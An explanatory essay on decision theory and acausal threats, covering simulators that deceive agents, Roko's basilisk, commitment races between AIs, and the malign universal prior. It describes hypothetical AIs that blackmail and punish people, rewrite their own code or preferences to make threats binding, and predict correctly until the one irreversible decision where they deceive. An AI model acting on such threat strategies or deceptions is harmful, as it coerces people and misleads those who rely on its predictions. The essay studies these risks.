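|---|---|---|
| CDT | 50.05% | 99.9% |
| EDT | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The EDT thirder obeys far too readily because she counts the copies twice, once in the probability that she is in the simulators' world and again when she treats her choice as evidence about what the other copies choose. Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, gives an example of this mistake, again with one awakening on heads and two on tails. Choosing Left pays 5 on heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each awakening on tails. Before the toss, always choosing Left is worth 2.5 and always choosing Right is worth 2. On waking, an EDT thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5, or about 1.67, and Right at 2/3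 × 2 × 2, or about 2.67, so she chooses Right.

Wyeth doubts that running many copies would help the simulators much. He told the commenter that a civilisation does not get a trillion times as much prior weight by running a trillion simulations instead of one. One argument for this is that, under the universal prior, a program that prints one copy's experiences has to specify which copy. Picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cuts each copy's weight by a factor of about a trillion, so all the copies together weigh about as much as a single simulation would. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes in the post, thinks that each simulation could weigh roughly as much as the original. If so, the number of copies would matter a great deal.

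### Whether experience corrects the mistake

Wyeth also argued that a CDT agent would learn from experience that she is not a copy. The commenter replied that she would learn nothing about this while the simulations match reality. Both hypotheses would make the same predictions, so the odds would stay where they started, at 999 to 1 in the example.

Wyeth answered that learning starts once the simulation would differ from the real world, for example by delivering a promised reward. Suppose that every copy gets its reward the day after it obeys. An original who obeys and gets nothing can conclude that she isn't one of those copies, so she will ignore the next promise. The commenter pointed out that this may be too late, because the simulators might ask for something irreversible, such as handing over all power to their agent, and promise the reward for afterwards.

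Wyeth added that threats may stay credible longer than promises, because a threat may be carried out only if the target disobeys. An obedient copy and an obedient original both go unpunished. The original could obey every day for years without seeing evidence against the threat, and might even take the lack of punishment as a sign that obedience works.

If the simulators in the example repeat their demand and punish each refusal immediately, the target could test the threat by refusing once. If nothing happens, she knows she is the original and need never obey again. The copies lose 9,990 in total from the test, but the original saves 5,000 on each occasion, so the test is worthwhile if she expects at least two demands. The simulators could defeat it by postponing all punishment until after the last demand, or by making the penalty much larger.

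Even if the target could see interventions, going a long time without seeing one might not reassure her. According to Dai, simulators could stop a simulation some time after intervening in it and use the computing power to start a new one that matches everything the original has seen. The copies would keep their combined weight even as the original's uneventful observations accumulated. Wyeth thinks the target should still learn eventually, because simulators would intervene only around important moments, which he takes to be moments a short program can pick out. There are few short programs, so these moments must become rarer over time. But he concedes that the fear of intervention could influence the target for many years, especially when she faces important decisions.

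The commenter ended by agreeing with Wyeth that real AI systems probably won't fall into this trap. The commenter expects the first superintelligent systems to reason with common-sense heuristics, as people do, and not as simple Bayesian reasoners with fixed priors. This forecast about how AI systems will reason does not restore the claim that CDT itself protects an agent.

### A causal reason to refuse blackmail

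Suspecting that she is a copy can also protect a CDT agent. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box if she thinks she might be the predictor's simulation and cares about the original's money. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies how far this approach extends. The paper does not discuss Mechanical Blackmail, but its method applies to it.

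Suppose the blackmailer makes her prediction by simulating the target reading the letter, and sends the real letter only if the simulated target pays. The target has a letter in front of her and cares only about what the original target loses.

If she expects to refuse, she also expects the simulation to refuse, so the original will never see a letter. Since she has one, she must be the simulation. She therefore refuses, because paying would cause the blackmailer to send the letter to the original, who would refuse and lose $1,000,000.

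If a CDT agent expects to pay, both the simulation and the original will see a letter, so she gives each a probability of one half of being her. Refusing would save the original $1,000 if she is the simulation but cost an extra $999,000 if she is the original, so she pays. In Newcomb's problem, doubt about whether she is the simulation is enough to change a CDT agent's choice. Here, it changes her choice only if she also expects to refuse.

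A CDT agent can even get stuck refusing when she would be better off paying. Suppose the blackmailer always writes to people who would pay, and by mistake also writes to 10% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then has an expected loss of $100,000, while a policy of paying loses only $1,000. But a thirder who expects to refuse thinks she is probably the simulation. If she is, paying would raise from 10% to 100% the chance that the original gets a letter, which she expects the original to refuse. The expected loss from this is greater than the expected saving from paying if she is the original, so she keeps refusing.

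### When a CDT agent acts like an FDT agent

These examples fit a general result. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) considers an agent who remembers nothing and sees only her current observation, which she may receive at several points in the world's history. Taylor shows that a CDT agent who follows the thirder's rule, also called the self-indication assumption (SIA), has no reason to depart from any policy that is best from the start. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging both fit her framework if the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

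The proof takes the best policy and changes it slightly, so that the agent does one act a little more often on some observation and another a little less often. To a first approximation, the effect on the policy's expected value is the sum of the effects at every point where she receives that observation, each weighted by how often she reaches it. A CDT thirder deciding which act is best now makes the same calculation, apart from a constant factor. If she preferred a different act, doing it slightly more often would improve the policy, so the policy could not have been the best one.

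Comments on Taylor's post trace the result to a 1997 paper by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein on decisions with imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets what she has seen or done. According to Cooper and colleagues, Oesterheld and Conitzer gave an exact version in 2022. A policy is ratifiable for a CDT thirder if and only if no shift of probability towards any act would initially increase its expected value. A policy can pass this test even when a much better one is available.

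The discussion of *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019) illustrates this with an absent-minded driver who passes two identical exits and cannot remember whether she has already passed the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so she should drive past both. But if she expects to take every exit, she knows she must be at the first one. She expects that if she drives on, she will take the second exit and get 0, so she leaves now and gets 1. A UDT agent avoids this because she chooses what to do at both exits together.

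Cooper and colleagues find a case in which even the worst possible policy is ratifiable. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma, but Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Theodora's choices are similar to Dorothea's but not identical, so Dorothea can model each choice as the result of three simulations of herself, where Theodora does what most of the simulations do five times out of six and the opposite otherwise. The two choices require six simulations in addition to the real Dorothea, so as a thirder she assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

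Dorothea then has three ratifiable policies. Cooperating with a probability of about 88% is the best policy available to her, with an expected payoff of about 2.19. Always defecting gives her about 2.08, and cooperating with a probability of about 36% gives her about 1.68, the lowest payoff of any policy. A CDT agent could search her ratifiable policies for the best one, but this may take more computing power than she has. Tewolde, Oesterheld, Conitzer and colleagues prove in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) that such searches are NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

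A CDT agent thus matches the policy that a UDT agent would choose only if she counts copies as a thirder, settles on the best of her ratifiable policies, and has copies that share her goals. A simulation that cared only about itself would have no reason to refuse the blackmailer for the original's sake.

The agreement can hold even when the predictor is inaccurate. The agent can treat a predictor who is right 75% of the time as someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate her or to guess. Cooper and colleagues extend this to any case in which the predictor's behaviour changes smoothly as the agent changes the probabilities of her acts. They also prove that if the behaviour can jump, then in some problems a CDT agent cannot follow the best policy under any reasonable beliefs about who she might be. The behaviour of a blackmailer who writes only to people with at least a 99.9% probability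 of paying jumps at that threshold, so the positive results do not cover her.

The CDT agent must also be unable to rule out that she is a copy. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. If a CDT agent can tell from her shoes which twin she is, she has no reason to think that her choice might be her sister's, and she defects. Similarly, a blackmailer might predict what the target would do without creating a simulation that the target could mistake for herself. A CDT agent who knew this would be certain that she was the original and would pay. An FDT agent would still refuse if the blackmailer's reasoning depended on the output of her decision procedure and was accurate enough.

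## Roko's basilisk and threateners who commit first

The best-known acausal threat, Roko's basilisk, comes from an AI that does not exist yet. It is far from clear that this AI would punish anyone, whereas the blackmailer's program ran automatically and the simulators were willing to punish disobedient copies.

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko wrote about a benevolent future AI vastly more intelligent than people. It would follow *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's name for a hypothetical algorithm that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. He thought it would especially target people who had considered this argument, because they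 would be better able to simulate the AI. Readers named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument would supposedly put a person in danger.

Roko meant this as a reason not to build such an AI. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic from the forum for about five years. According to LessWrong's own article on the episode, most users rejected the argument, but the ban made it famous and led outsiders to assume the forum's users believed it. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right. He had feared that some variant of the argument might work, and he saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it.

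### The four pairings

Suppose that helping the AI would lower the target's utility by 40 and raise the AI's by 40, and that punishing her would lower her utility by 100 and the AI's by 5.

A CDT AI would not give up 5 to punish a target for her past choice, just as a CDT Bob would not punish Alice. A target who understands this has no reason to help, whichever theory she follows. A CDT AI might still punish her to influence people who have yet to choose. It might also punish her if it suspected that it was only her simulation of the AI, but a person's idea of a future AI is hardly detailed enough to raise that suspicion.

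An FDT AI, like a UDT Bob, compares whole policies. What it gains from each policy depends on how she would respond.

| AI's policy | Target who helps if she foresees punishment | Target who refuses either way |
|---|---|---|
| Punish refusal | Gains 40 | Loses 5 |
| Never punish | 0 | 0 |

A CDT target will usually help an FDT AI. The AI will act after she does, so refusing would cause the punishment, and she would rather lose 40 by helping than 100 by being punished. She has no reason to help if she expects to be dead by then and cares only about herself. But if the AI punishes copies of people who have died, she may wonder whether she is one of those copies, and she will help if she thinks the probability is above 40%.

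If the AI punishes only when it predicts that punishing her will make her help, an FDT target refuses, as she refuses to pay the blackmailer, and loses nothing. If the AI would punish refusal whatever it predicted, she helps, as a CDT target would.

| | CDT threatener | FDT threatener |
|---|---|---|
| CDT target | No punishment, no help | She helps if punishment could reach her or she may be a copy |
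| FDT target | No punishment, no help | She refuses and escapes punishment if the threat depends on her predicted compliance |

Nobody has proved that FDT agents resist blackmail in general. LessWrong's article lists defining a blackmail-free equilibrium as an open problem. An FDT threatener would like to be the kind of agent that punishes every refusal, while an FDT target would like to be the kind that refuses every threat. FDT does not determine which should adapt to the other.

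### Whether only believers are at risk

In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In passages reproduced in LessWrong's article, *Slate* claimed that it endangers only people who accept the ideas behind it, including timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. The pairings suggest almost the opposite, because the CDT target is the one who gives in to an FDT AI. She needs no acausal reasoning to do so, only the belief that refusing will get her punished. The AI does have to reason acausally, unless something else has already bound it to punish.

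*Slate*'s claim about knowledge is closer to the truth. A person who has never imagined the AI cannot respond to its threat, so the AI gains nothing by threatening her. Someone with only a vague idea of the AI is in much the same position. Suppose she has read a few forum posts and puts the chance of punishment at 30%. Because she cannot inspect the AI's code, her estimate would be 30% whether or not it was going to punish her. An FDT AI therefore has no more reason than a CDT AI to spend 5 on punishing her. Her fear might make her help, but the AI would get that help even if it never punished her.

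Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2014. The AI would most like people to believe in the punishment without having to carry it out. A target would need to know the AI very well to rule out such a bluff, and he thought that nobody on Earth did, even someone who was trying to be blackmailed. In his angry reply to Roko in 2010, he had already told readers to ignore acausal blackmail and not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive for blackmail. He also denied that an AI with humane values would torture people, since most people abhor torture and blackmail.

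Another objection is that different possible AIs might make conflicting demands. One might punish people who did not help to build it, and a rival might punish those who did. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the punishment for disbelief might be infinite, faces the same objection because there might be rival gods. In the example, a person who simply weighs the risks should help only if the first AI's punishment is at least 40 percentage points more likely than its rival's. But if the punishment were a loss of 1,000,000, a difference of 0.004 percentage points would be enough. The objection therefore works against extreme punishments only if the two probabilities are almost equal.

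In a forum discussion of acausal extortion, one participant doubted that threats from opposing possible AIs would cancel out. An AI that punishes people for not helping it seemed simpler, and so more likely, than one that punishes people for obeying another AI. The discussion included a comparison with strong chess programs, which we can expect to sacrifice a pawn more readily than a queen even though we cannot predict their moves. We can expect this because we know the programs are trying to win. Nobody knows who will build a future superintelligence, what it will want or how it will decide, so a small difference between the probabilities of the two threats is little more than a guess. Acting on that guess would also reward any AI that could make its own threat seem slightly more likely.

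### Committing before looking

So far, the FDT target has been safe because the AI takes her policy into account before choosing its own. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) examines what happens when agents have a reason not to wait. It describes agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and disregard how their options came about. These agents threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves.

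Two such agents might play Chicken, in which they drive towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other can only swerve or crash, so he swerves. Each therefore wants to be the first to give up the ability to swerve.

An agent commits first if it fixes its policy before learning the other's, regardless of which agent exists earlier in time. An AI built centuries after the target was born can still commit first, by resolving to punish refusal before it works out how she would respond. If she then works out what it has resolved to do, she must choose her response with its policy already fixed. She could equally resolve to refuse before thinking about the AI at all.

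An agent that becomes updateless is still in a commitment race. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and the agent still has to decide how long to think beforehand. If it thinks too little, it may commit to something foolish, but if it thinks for longer, it may discover that another agent has already committed, and its policy will then be a response to that commitment.

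The worst outcome comes from incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies heavily but define bullying differently. One applies the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

Suppose two AIs, N and K, could each gain up to 10 from a deal. N can have its full 10 as long as K takes no more than 5, and every unit K takes beyond 5 costs N two. The Nash solution gives N 10 and K 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If N holds to the Nash solution and K to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, N sees K's demand for 6.7 as bullying, and K sees N's demand for 10 the same way. Both then carry out their punishments, although either agreement would have been better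 for both than fighting.

Kokotajlo says he holds these claims weakly, and he answers several objections to them. Ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, but he replies that an AI could commit itself more firmly by changing its own code, and its victims might find it harder to retaliate. An intelligent AI might see that committing early is dangerous, but each AI would still gain by committing slightly sooner than the others.

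A commenter on the post objected that a commitment achieves nothing unless the other side observes it. A driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold, so that her opponent would gain nothing by throwing out his steering wheel. Kokotajlo thought this mattered less between acausal parties, who learn of commitments by modelling each other's reasoning. But a target can avoid learning of a commitment by not modelling the threatener, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommended in 2010.

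### How many threateners would spare a refuser

Suppose a target loses 40 by paying a threatener and 100 if a threat is carried out. A share *r* of threateners spare targets who would refuse, usually by never threatening them. The rest committed to their threats without considering the target's policy, and they punish every refusal.

A policy of paying loses 40. A policy of refusing has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − *r*), so refusing is better only if *r* is above 0.6.

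| Share who spare refusers | Expected loss from refusing | Loss from paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 40 |
| 30% | 70 | 40 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 |
| 70% | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 10 | 40 |

A harsher threat raises the threshold. If the punishment were a loss of 1,000, refusing would be better only if more than 96% of threateners spared refusers. The target could lower the threshold by making payment worse for herself. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of publicly announcing that one will never give in, so that giving in would also damage one's credibility. If this added 70 to the loss from paying, the target would rather suffer the original, milder punishment than pay, even if no threatener ever spared a refuser. The announcement would deter threateners who take notice of it, but it would not stop one who had already committed.

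CDT and FDT targets can agree on all the probabilities and losses and still act differently once a threat has arrived. Suppose that 70% of threateners threaten only people they predict will pay, and the other 30% threaten everyone. A threatened target loses 40 if she pays and 100 if she refuses. An FDT target adopts a policy of refusing, because it loses 30 on average and a policy of paying loses 40. If she receives a threat anyway, she can infer that it comes from one of the 30%. A CDT target in her position would pay 40 to avoid losing 100. The FDT target still refuses if this inference is her only way to tell the two kinds of threatener apart, because a policy of paying whenever a threat arrived would bring threats from the other 70% too.

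If she could recognise the committed threateners some other way, she might pay them and refuse everyone else. Her expected loss would then fall to 12. But the other threateners would have a reason to commit too. If they all did, she would lose 40 every time, which is worse than if she had refused them all.

Commenters discussed this difficulty under Mikhail Samin's post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. One pointed out that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder, which cannot model her or respond to her policy. Threateners therefore have an incentive to become like boulders. Another commenter thought companies already do something similar when they put customers through to staff with no authority to negotiate.

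Samin's answer depends on why the boulder is there. An FDT agent swerves to avoid a boulder that rolled down a hill by itself, but not a person who committed to act like a boulder because he expected agents to swerve. This protects her from threateners whose decision to commit depended on what they expected agents like her to do. She is still punished if their expectations were wrong and nothing about her could have changed them.

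### Giving in some of the time

A target can give in to a threat some of the time, rather than always or never. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. He regards $5 each as fair. If the proposer demands $6, Yudkowsky accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by making the unfair demand. If the proposer sincerely believes that $6 is fair, the two still reach a deal about five times out of six.

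Samin's post extends this approach to threats. In the running example, a threatener gains 40 if the target pays and loses 5 if he punishes her. If she pays with probability *p*, he expects 40*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below 1/9. She can therefore pay about 11% of the time without making it profitable to threaten her. This hardly helps her against committed threateners, against whom she still loses about 93 on average.

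If the threatener would lose 100 by punishing her, she could safely give in just under 71% of the time. She would then lose about 57 on average to a committed threatener, and the share of threateners who would need to respond to her policy would fall from 60% to about 30%. So giving in some of the time is most useful against threats that would hurt both sides.

Yudkowsky concluded that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Kokotajlo replied that he also expected sophisticated agents to handle these situations well, but worried that an AI might make its commitments before it becomes sophisticated. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer to one game into a general decision theory.

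In a comment on Samin's post, someone from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, raised a deeper problem. A target wants to refuse whatever the threatener does, so that threateners learn not to threaten her. A threatener wants to punish refusal whatever the target does, so that targets learn to give in. Each has the same reason to ignore the other's policy. Targets might have an advantage because they can cooperate against threateners, but the commenter thought other considerations could favour the threateners. Refusing removes the incentive to threaten only if threateners respond to incentives, and a target's policy of refusing gives them a reason to stop doing so.

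### What separates a threat from an offer

An agent who never gives in to threats must also be able to recognise them. Suppose a man asks a homeowner for 40 and tells her that she will otherwise lose 100. He is threatening her if he means to smash her windows, but he is making an offer if he is a roofer and the next storm will flood her house unless he repairs the roof. In both cases she loses 40 if she pays and 100 if she doesn't, so she cannot tell from these payoffs whether the demand is a threat. If she refused every such demand, she would lose 60 more than she had to when the man was a roofer, but if she accepted every one, she would attract people who threaten to smash her windows.

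The difference lies in the baseline, or what would have happened to her otherwise. The simplest baseline assumes that the man does nothing. She would then have lost nothing in the window-smasher example and 100 in the storm example. This baseline works less well if a passer-by demands $1,000 to rescue a drowning child. The child drowns if he does nothing, so by this test he is making an offer, though many people would call it extortion. The baseline could instead be what he ought to do, but the parties may disagree about that. When firefighters strike, for example, the city and the union may each accuse the other of putting lives at risk.

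Another proposal is to ask what the other party would do if he thought the target could not respond to incentives. A passer-by who would have rescued the child anyway is threatening to withhold his help, while one who would have walked on is offering it. Elhauge's legal test uses a similar baseline, namely what would happen if threats were impossible.

A commenter under Samin's post suggested that an announcement is a threat only if carrying it out would leave the person making it worse off than if he had never made it. Otherwise, he is only saying what he would do in his own interest. A bank recovers some of its money by repossessing a house after missed mortgage payments, so its warning is not a threat, and a borrower who ignored it as one would lose her home. Roko's AI would lose 5 by punishing a refuser, so its announcement is a threat.

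A threatener could get around this test by changing its own preferences. If the AI altered itself to enjoy punishing refusers, punishing them would no longer make it worse off. Samin therefore adds that an act still counts as a threat if somebody acquired or created the preference behind it in order to influence the target. To apply this rule, she has to know where the threatener's preferences came from. She might be able to investigate a bank's motives, but she would have to infer a distant AI's history from her own model of it.

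Criminal punishment is also hard to classify. Samin argues that prison can be justified as a way to stop people from committing more crimes, but that punishment that exists only to deter would not work on smarter agents. Another commenter replies that a state has good reason to punish even those who ignore its threats, because doing so deters others. On that view, someone who refuses to be deterred will go to prison without making the state less willing to punish.

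In a passage quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, which cannot respond to anything, unless the agent faces someone who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. An agent gains from being able to accept mutually beneficial trades, which a rock cannot do, but in his view it gains nothing from being able to respond to threats.

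The second claim depends on how threateners treat rocks. In the earlier illustration, *r* is also the share of threateners who would spare a rock. If *r* is 0.9, a rock loses 10 on average and an agent who gives in loses 40, so being able to give in harms her. If *r* is 0.3, the rock loses 70 and the agent still loses 40, so being able to give in saves her 30.

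## Simulated civilisations that try to steer the universal prior

In 2010 Yudkowsky advised readers not to think about distant blackmailers in detail. That advice would not protect an agent who relies on the universal prior, which already gives some weight to every program, including programs that contain blackmailers. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that such programs could end up with most of the weight. A program can print a correct record of the agent's observations by simulating a universe whose inhabitants have worked out what she will see. The inhabitants might predict her observations accurately for years and then mislead her about one decision that matters to them.

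Christiano later admitted that his post had been unclear. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates the argument with examples and replies to objections. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on the argument and its variants, dated from 2018 to 2025.

### How a civilisation gets into the prior

Xu starts with an imaginary programming language, python^10, in which programmers must type every character ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The language keeps Python's "exec" command, which runs quoted text as a program. For almost any task, the shortest python^10 program therefore uses "exec" to run ordinary Python. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacked, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type next might simulate another universe whose inhabitants are simulating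 ours.

The universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, regardless of how long they take to run. A program that simulates the whole universe from its beginning may be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, because the universe had simpler starting conditions.

Some very short programs describe universes that could support life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. If life evolves in such a universe and spreads, it will eventually control much of what happens there. The program doesn't have to describe these inhabitants, so they add nothing to its length.

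The inhabitants of a simulated civilisation may discover that their physics is simple enough to fit in a short program. They can then infer that programs that simulate them have weight in any universal prior that someone uses elsewhere, and that their own behaviour affects what those programs output.

A program that simulates a universe needs a rule for turning that universe into an output of zeros and ones. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control its output by moving iron. This rule is too complicated to have much weight in the prior, so inhabitants who wanted influence would look for simpler ones, such as a rule that reads a single cell at regular intervals. They could also use many channels at once. Christiano suggests they might run physics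 experiments at unprecedented energies, arrange matter in star-sized clumps or build a quadrillion cameras.

Finally, the inhabitants choose what to print. They simulate other universes and look for agents who use the universal prior to make important decisions. They copy one agent's observations up to her decision, then add whatever continuation would lead her to act as they want. In Xu's example, she is deciding which program to write and run next, and they want her to choose one that shares their values or recreates them in her universe.

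Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. It would be longer if the programmer had to write the deception into it, but here the program contains only a universe and a reading rule, and the deception comes from the inhabitants' plans.

A commenter who debated the argument with Christiano raised a different objection, that the inhabitants don't know which reading rule applies to them. For every program that reads their signal as a 1, an equally long program reads it as a 0, so they seem unable to favour either digit. Christiano answered that a wrong guess would spoil the whole string and not just its last digit. For example, if the agent has seen 0110 and they want her to expect a 1, they encode 01101. A program that swaps the digits prints 10010, which doesn't match what she has seen, so she has already eliminated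 it, and only programs that read the signal as intended can still affect her predictions.

Switching from CDT to FDT gives an agent little protection here, because both theories start from her beliefs. If a malign program with most of the weight predicts disaster after every act except the one its inhabitants want, a CDT agent and an FDT agent both choose that act. The FDT agent can also ask whether anyone would have tried to deceive her if she were known to ignore such predictions, but she would need to trust some of her beliefs to answer.

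### Counting the bits

The malign program doesn't have to be short in absolute terms. It only has to compete with the true program, which is itself long.

| Part of the program | True hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The universe | Laws and starting conditions of the agent's universe | Laws and starting conditions of the simulators' universe |
| The reading rule | Finds the agent's sensor | Finds a channel the simulators control |
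| The target | No further cost | The simulators' choice of this agent from all their targets |

Specifying the sensor may take more bits than any other part of the true hypothesis. A camera's record is an arbitrary pattern of magnetised spots on a hard drive, and nothing in the laws of physics singles it out. The simulators can choose a channel that is much easier to describe. Christiano illustrates this with two admittedly arbitrary figures. Perhaps a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of reading rules find one particular camera on Earth, while a fraction 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the highest-energy events in the universe. If the two universes take equally many bits to describe, the simulators' hypothesis is 400 bits shorter. It would still be 300 bits shorter if the simulators had to choose the agent from 2¹⁰⁰ equally attractive targets.

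The simulators can also save bits by being selective. Suppose only one string in a quadrillion feeds into a decision worth influencing. Simulators who ignore all the others can give each remaining string a quadrillion times as much of their output, which is worth about 50 bits, because 2⁵⁰ is roughly a quadrillion. The true hypothesis gets no such saving because, as Christiano points out, a camera that a robot uses to make decisions is more important than other places on Earth but no simpler.

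Xu offers rough guesses for several of these quantities.

| Quantity | Xu's guess | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a universe that produces agents, with its reading rule | 10 to 1,000 bytes | 80 to 8,000 |
| Share of universes whose version of the prior favours the simulators | One in a million to one in a billion | Saves 20 to 30 |
| Share of decisions that are important | One in 1,000 | Saves 10 |
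| Information in the agent's observations | At least a million bytes | At least 8 million |

The second row arises because program lengths depend on the programming language. Simulators can concentrate on agents whose language makes the simulators' own universe short to describe, and give up accuracy everywhere else.

For the first row, Xu notes that programmers have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. He takes the shortest version, which a friend thought contained only about 4 bytes of real information. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8 × 8 square and at most 2 for the reading rule, and rounds the total up to about 16. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate, because Xu gives no example of a small pattern that leads to intelligent life. He does mention that a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever, and that one of 12 cells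 can copy itself in a variant of the game.

Xu's last figure is meant to show that a program has plenty of room to specify a civilisation. An agent who knows that she is using a certain version of the universal prior to make an important decision has made very specific observations. Any program that matches them will be at least a million bytes long. Specifying the simulators' universe takes at most 1,000 of those bytes, and the rest could be used to specify simulators who care about this decision. But the true hypothesis has just as much room, so the figure does not show which hypothesis is shorter. Xu acknowledges that his estimate may have the reasoning backwards.

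The commenter who debated Christiano suggested that a third kind of program could outweigh both. It would search directly for strings that matter to decision-makers and print them, without simulating a civilisation to choose them. It would get the discount for being selective but contain no one with a reason to deceive. The commenter estimated how many bits each program would need.

| What the program must specify | Commenter's estimate in bits |
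|---|---|
| A universe where agents emerge | 18 |
| Output that starts late enough for them to control it | 18 |
| Agents who guess the right channel | 40 |
| Agents who decide to imitate important strings | 15 |
| Agents who later deceive | 5 |
| **Total for the malign program** | **96** |
| **Direct search for important strings** | **30** |

On these figures the direct search is 66 bits shorter, and the malign program's weight is negligible. Christiano replied that the malign program could also take a shortcut by searching many universes for signals deliberately made easy to find, which he thought would be easier to specify than "important decisions". The commenter then lowered the estimate for the channel from 40 bits to 25, which still left a gap of 51. Neither had written out a program, and the commenter's plausible range for the channel was originally 18 to 150 bits. Although 51 bits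 is an enormous difference in probability, it is small compared with that uncertainty.

### Whether enough data removes the influence

Solomonoff induction, the method of predicting with the universal prior, has a mathematical guarantee that seems to rule out lasting deception. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), if some computable process generates the observations, an agent who uses the prior will predict accurately once she has seen enough of them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) states a strong form of this result, in which her probabilities for the whole future merge with the true ones.

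In the simplest case, the true hypothesis is a program of *L* bits that prints every observation correctly. It always contributes at least 2^(−*L*) to the probability of the observed sequence. That probability is the product of the probabilities the agent gave to each digit just before she saw it, so the product can never fall below 2^(−*L*). Whenever she gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, so she can do this at most *L* times, however long she goes on predicting.

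In a review of Xu's post, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, used this guarantee to criticise the argument. A malign program does no harm if its predictions are always true, and it loses its weight as soon as the agent sees that one was false. Simulators therefore have no influence in the long run, and Wentworth concludes that an agent could avoid the problem by collecting enough data before she uses any predictions. He adds that she could never know how much is enough, because nobody can compute the relevant constant.

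The guarantee limits how many mistakes the agent makes, but not when she makes them. If she gives the correct digit a probability of only 0.1%, she uses up about 10 of her 1,000 bits. She might make this mistake after a million correct predictions, on the one occasion when she cannot undo her choice.

Christiano's reply to Wentworth relies on a similar point, that on some important decisions the agent never learns whether the prediction was right. If she asks which of two plans would work out better over the next century, she will see only the results of the plan she picks. Simulators who can recognise such questions could lie only about these and answer all the others truthfully, so no observation would count against them.

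Christiano agrees that malign programs wouldn't matter much if the agent got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from her mistakes. Each deception would then reduce the simulators' weight, which would limit the total harm. But if a single mistake could be catastrophic, the simulators can wait for that decision before deceiving her. He thinks waiting is probably easier for them than collecting more data is for her.

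Wentworth agreed that feedback was the better framing, but he thought the main issue was whether the agent can tell which decision is right. If she can, she could eliminate malign programs beforehand by preparing examples of every kind of decision that simulators might recognise. Christiano answered that she would also have to find the relevant examples. If she missed one, she might have no chance to correct the first failure.

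Wentworth also noticed that the guarantee applies only if a computable process generates the observations. The universal prior is not computable, so a world that responds to predictions made with it isn't computable either. An agent who acts on her predictions changes what she sees next, so the guarantee no longer applies to her. Wentworth therefore thinks the danger comes from combining the prior with particular environments, and he expects it to disappear once researchers understand how to reason about worlds that contain the reasoner. Christiano doubts this, because he expects that an agent who used ordinary mathematical reasoning to estimate features of the universal prior could run into similar trouble, even in a computable universe.

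### A prior that nobody can compute

Nobody can compute the universal prior, which also causes trouble for the simulators. In August 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist asked whom they are supposed to be targeting. The simulators live inside a program, so they cannot compute the universal prior or simulate a universe in which someone else does. At best, they can find people who use some computable approximation.

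Anyone using the universal prior in practice needs answers in a reasonable time, so nostalgebraist expects them to use an approximation that favours programs that run quickly. It would give little weight to the simulators' program, which is short but extremely slow because it has to run an entire universe, including all its irrelevant galaxies, before anyone in it makes a prediction. The approximation is the only version of the prior the simulators could analyse, but their influence would be limited to the exact one.

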